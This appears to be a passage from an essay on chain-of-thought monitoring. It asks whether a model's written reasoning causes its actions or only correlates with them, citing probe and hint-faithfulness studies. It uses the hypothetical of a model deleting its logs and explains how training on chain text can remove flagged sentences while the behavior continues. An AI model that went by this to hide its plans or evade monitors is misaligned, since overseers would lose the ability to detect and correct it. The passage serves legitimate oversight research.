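On the sceptical reading, the model's decision doesn't depend on what it writes, so the text offers little assurance. This reading is most convincing for steps that are meant to reassure. If a model writes "I checked that this command is safe" and this step has no effect on its decision, the sentence gives no reason to think that a failed check would have stopped the model from running the command.

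Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the text can also lag behind the computation. In DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, probes on the activations could often predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. This was especially common on easy questions that mainly require recalling a fact. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to reason their way to the answer as they wrote. Backtracking and other changes of direction appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the predicted answer. A backtracking sentence could therefore reflect real uncertainty even if its text has little effect on the answer.

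The favorable reading relies on the fact that text can be evidence of a model's behavior without causing it, just as smoke is good evidence of a fire. Monitoring uses observation of the text, which Pearl calls "seeing", whereas measuring a step's effect requires intervening on the step, which he calls "doing".

Suppose a model deletes its logs in 100 of 10,000 runs. It writes "I'll delete the logs" in 90 of those runs and in 198 of the others, where it then does something else or tries and fails. Suppose also that removing the sentence never changes what the model does, so the sentence's effect is zero. Even so, 90 of the 288 runs with the sentence, or 31 percent, end in deletion, compared with 1 percent of all runs. A monitor that flagged the sentence would catch 90 of the 100 deletions.

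Redundancy can help a monitor. If a model states a harmful plan in two places, the monitor has two chances to notice it, even if neither sentence affects the answer on its own.

A large effect doesn't guarantee that the chain reveals everything relevant to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints that changed their answers, and in at least 80 percent of these cases the chain didn't mention the hint. Many of these chains passed other tests of faithfulness, such as whether the answer changes when three dots replace the chain. Like Macar and colleagues, they found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain that never mentions it. They are right that such a chain helps produce the answer, but someone who reads it to find out why the model chose that answer would still miss the hint.

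They argue that much of this is incompleteness, because the models mention hints more often when given more attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains. A model that mentions the hint in 13 percent of its chains would have about the same chance, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Extra attempts help a monitor that can rerun the model many times, but not one that sees only a single chain. They made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

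The effect of a step matters more for how long monitoring will keep working. If the sentence about deleting logs has no effect, training that penalizes the sentence could remove it without stopping the deletions, and the correlation the monitor relied on would disappear. If the model has to write down a long plan to carry it out, it can't stop writing it down so easily, but it could still learn to word the plan differently. A developer who trains on the text of the chains therefore has to measure again afterwards how many known cases of misbehavior the monitor catches.
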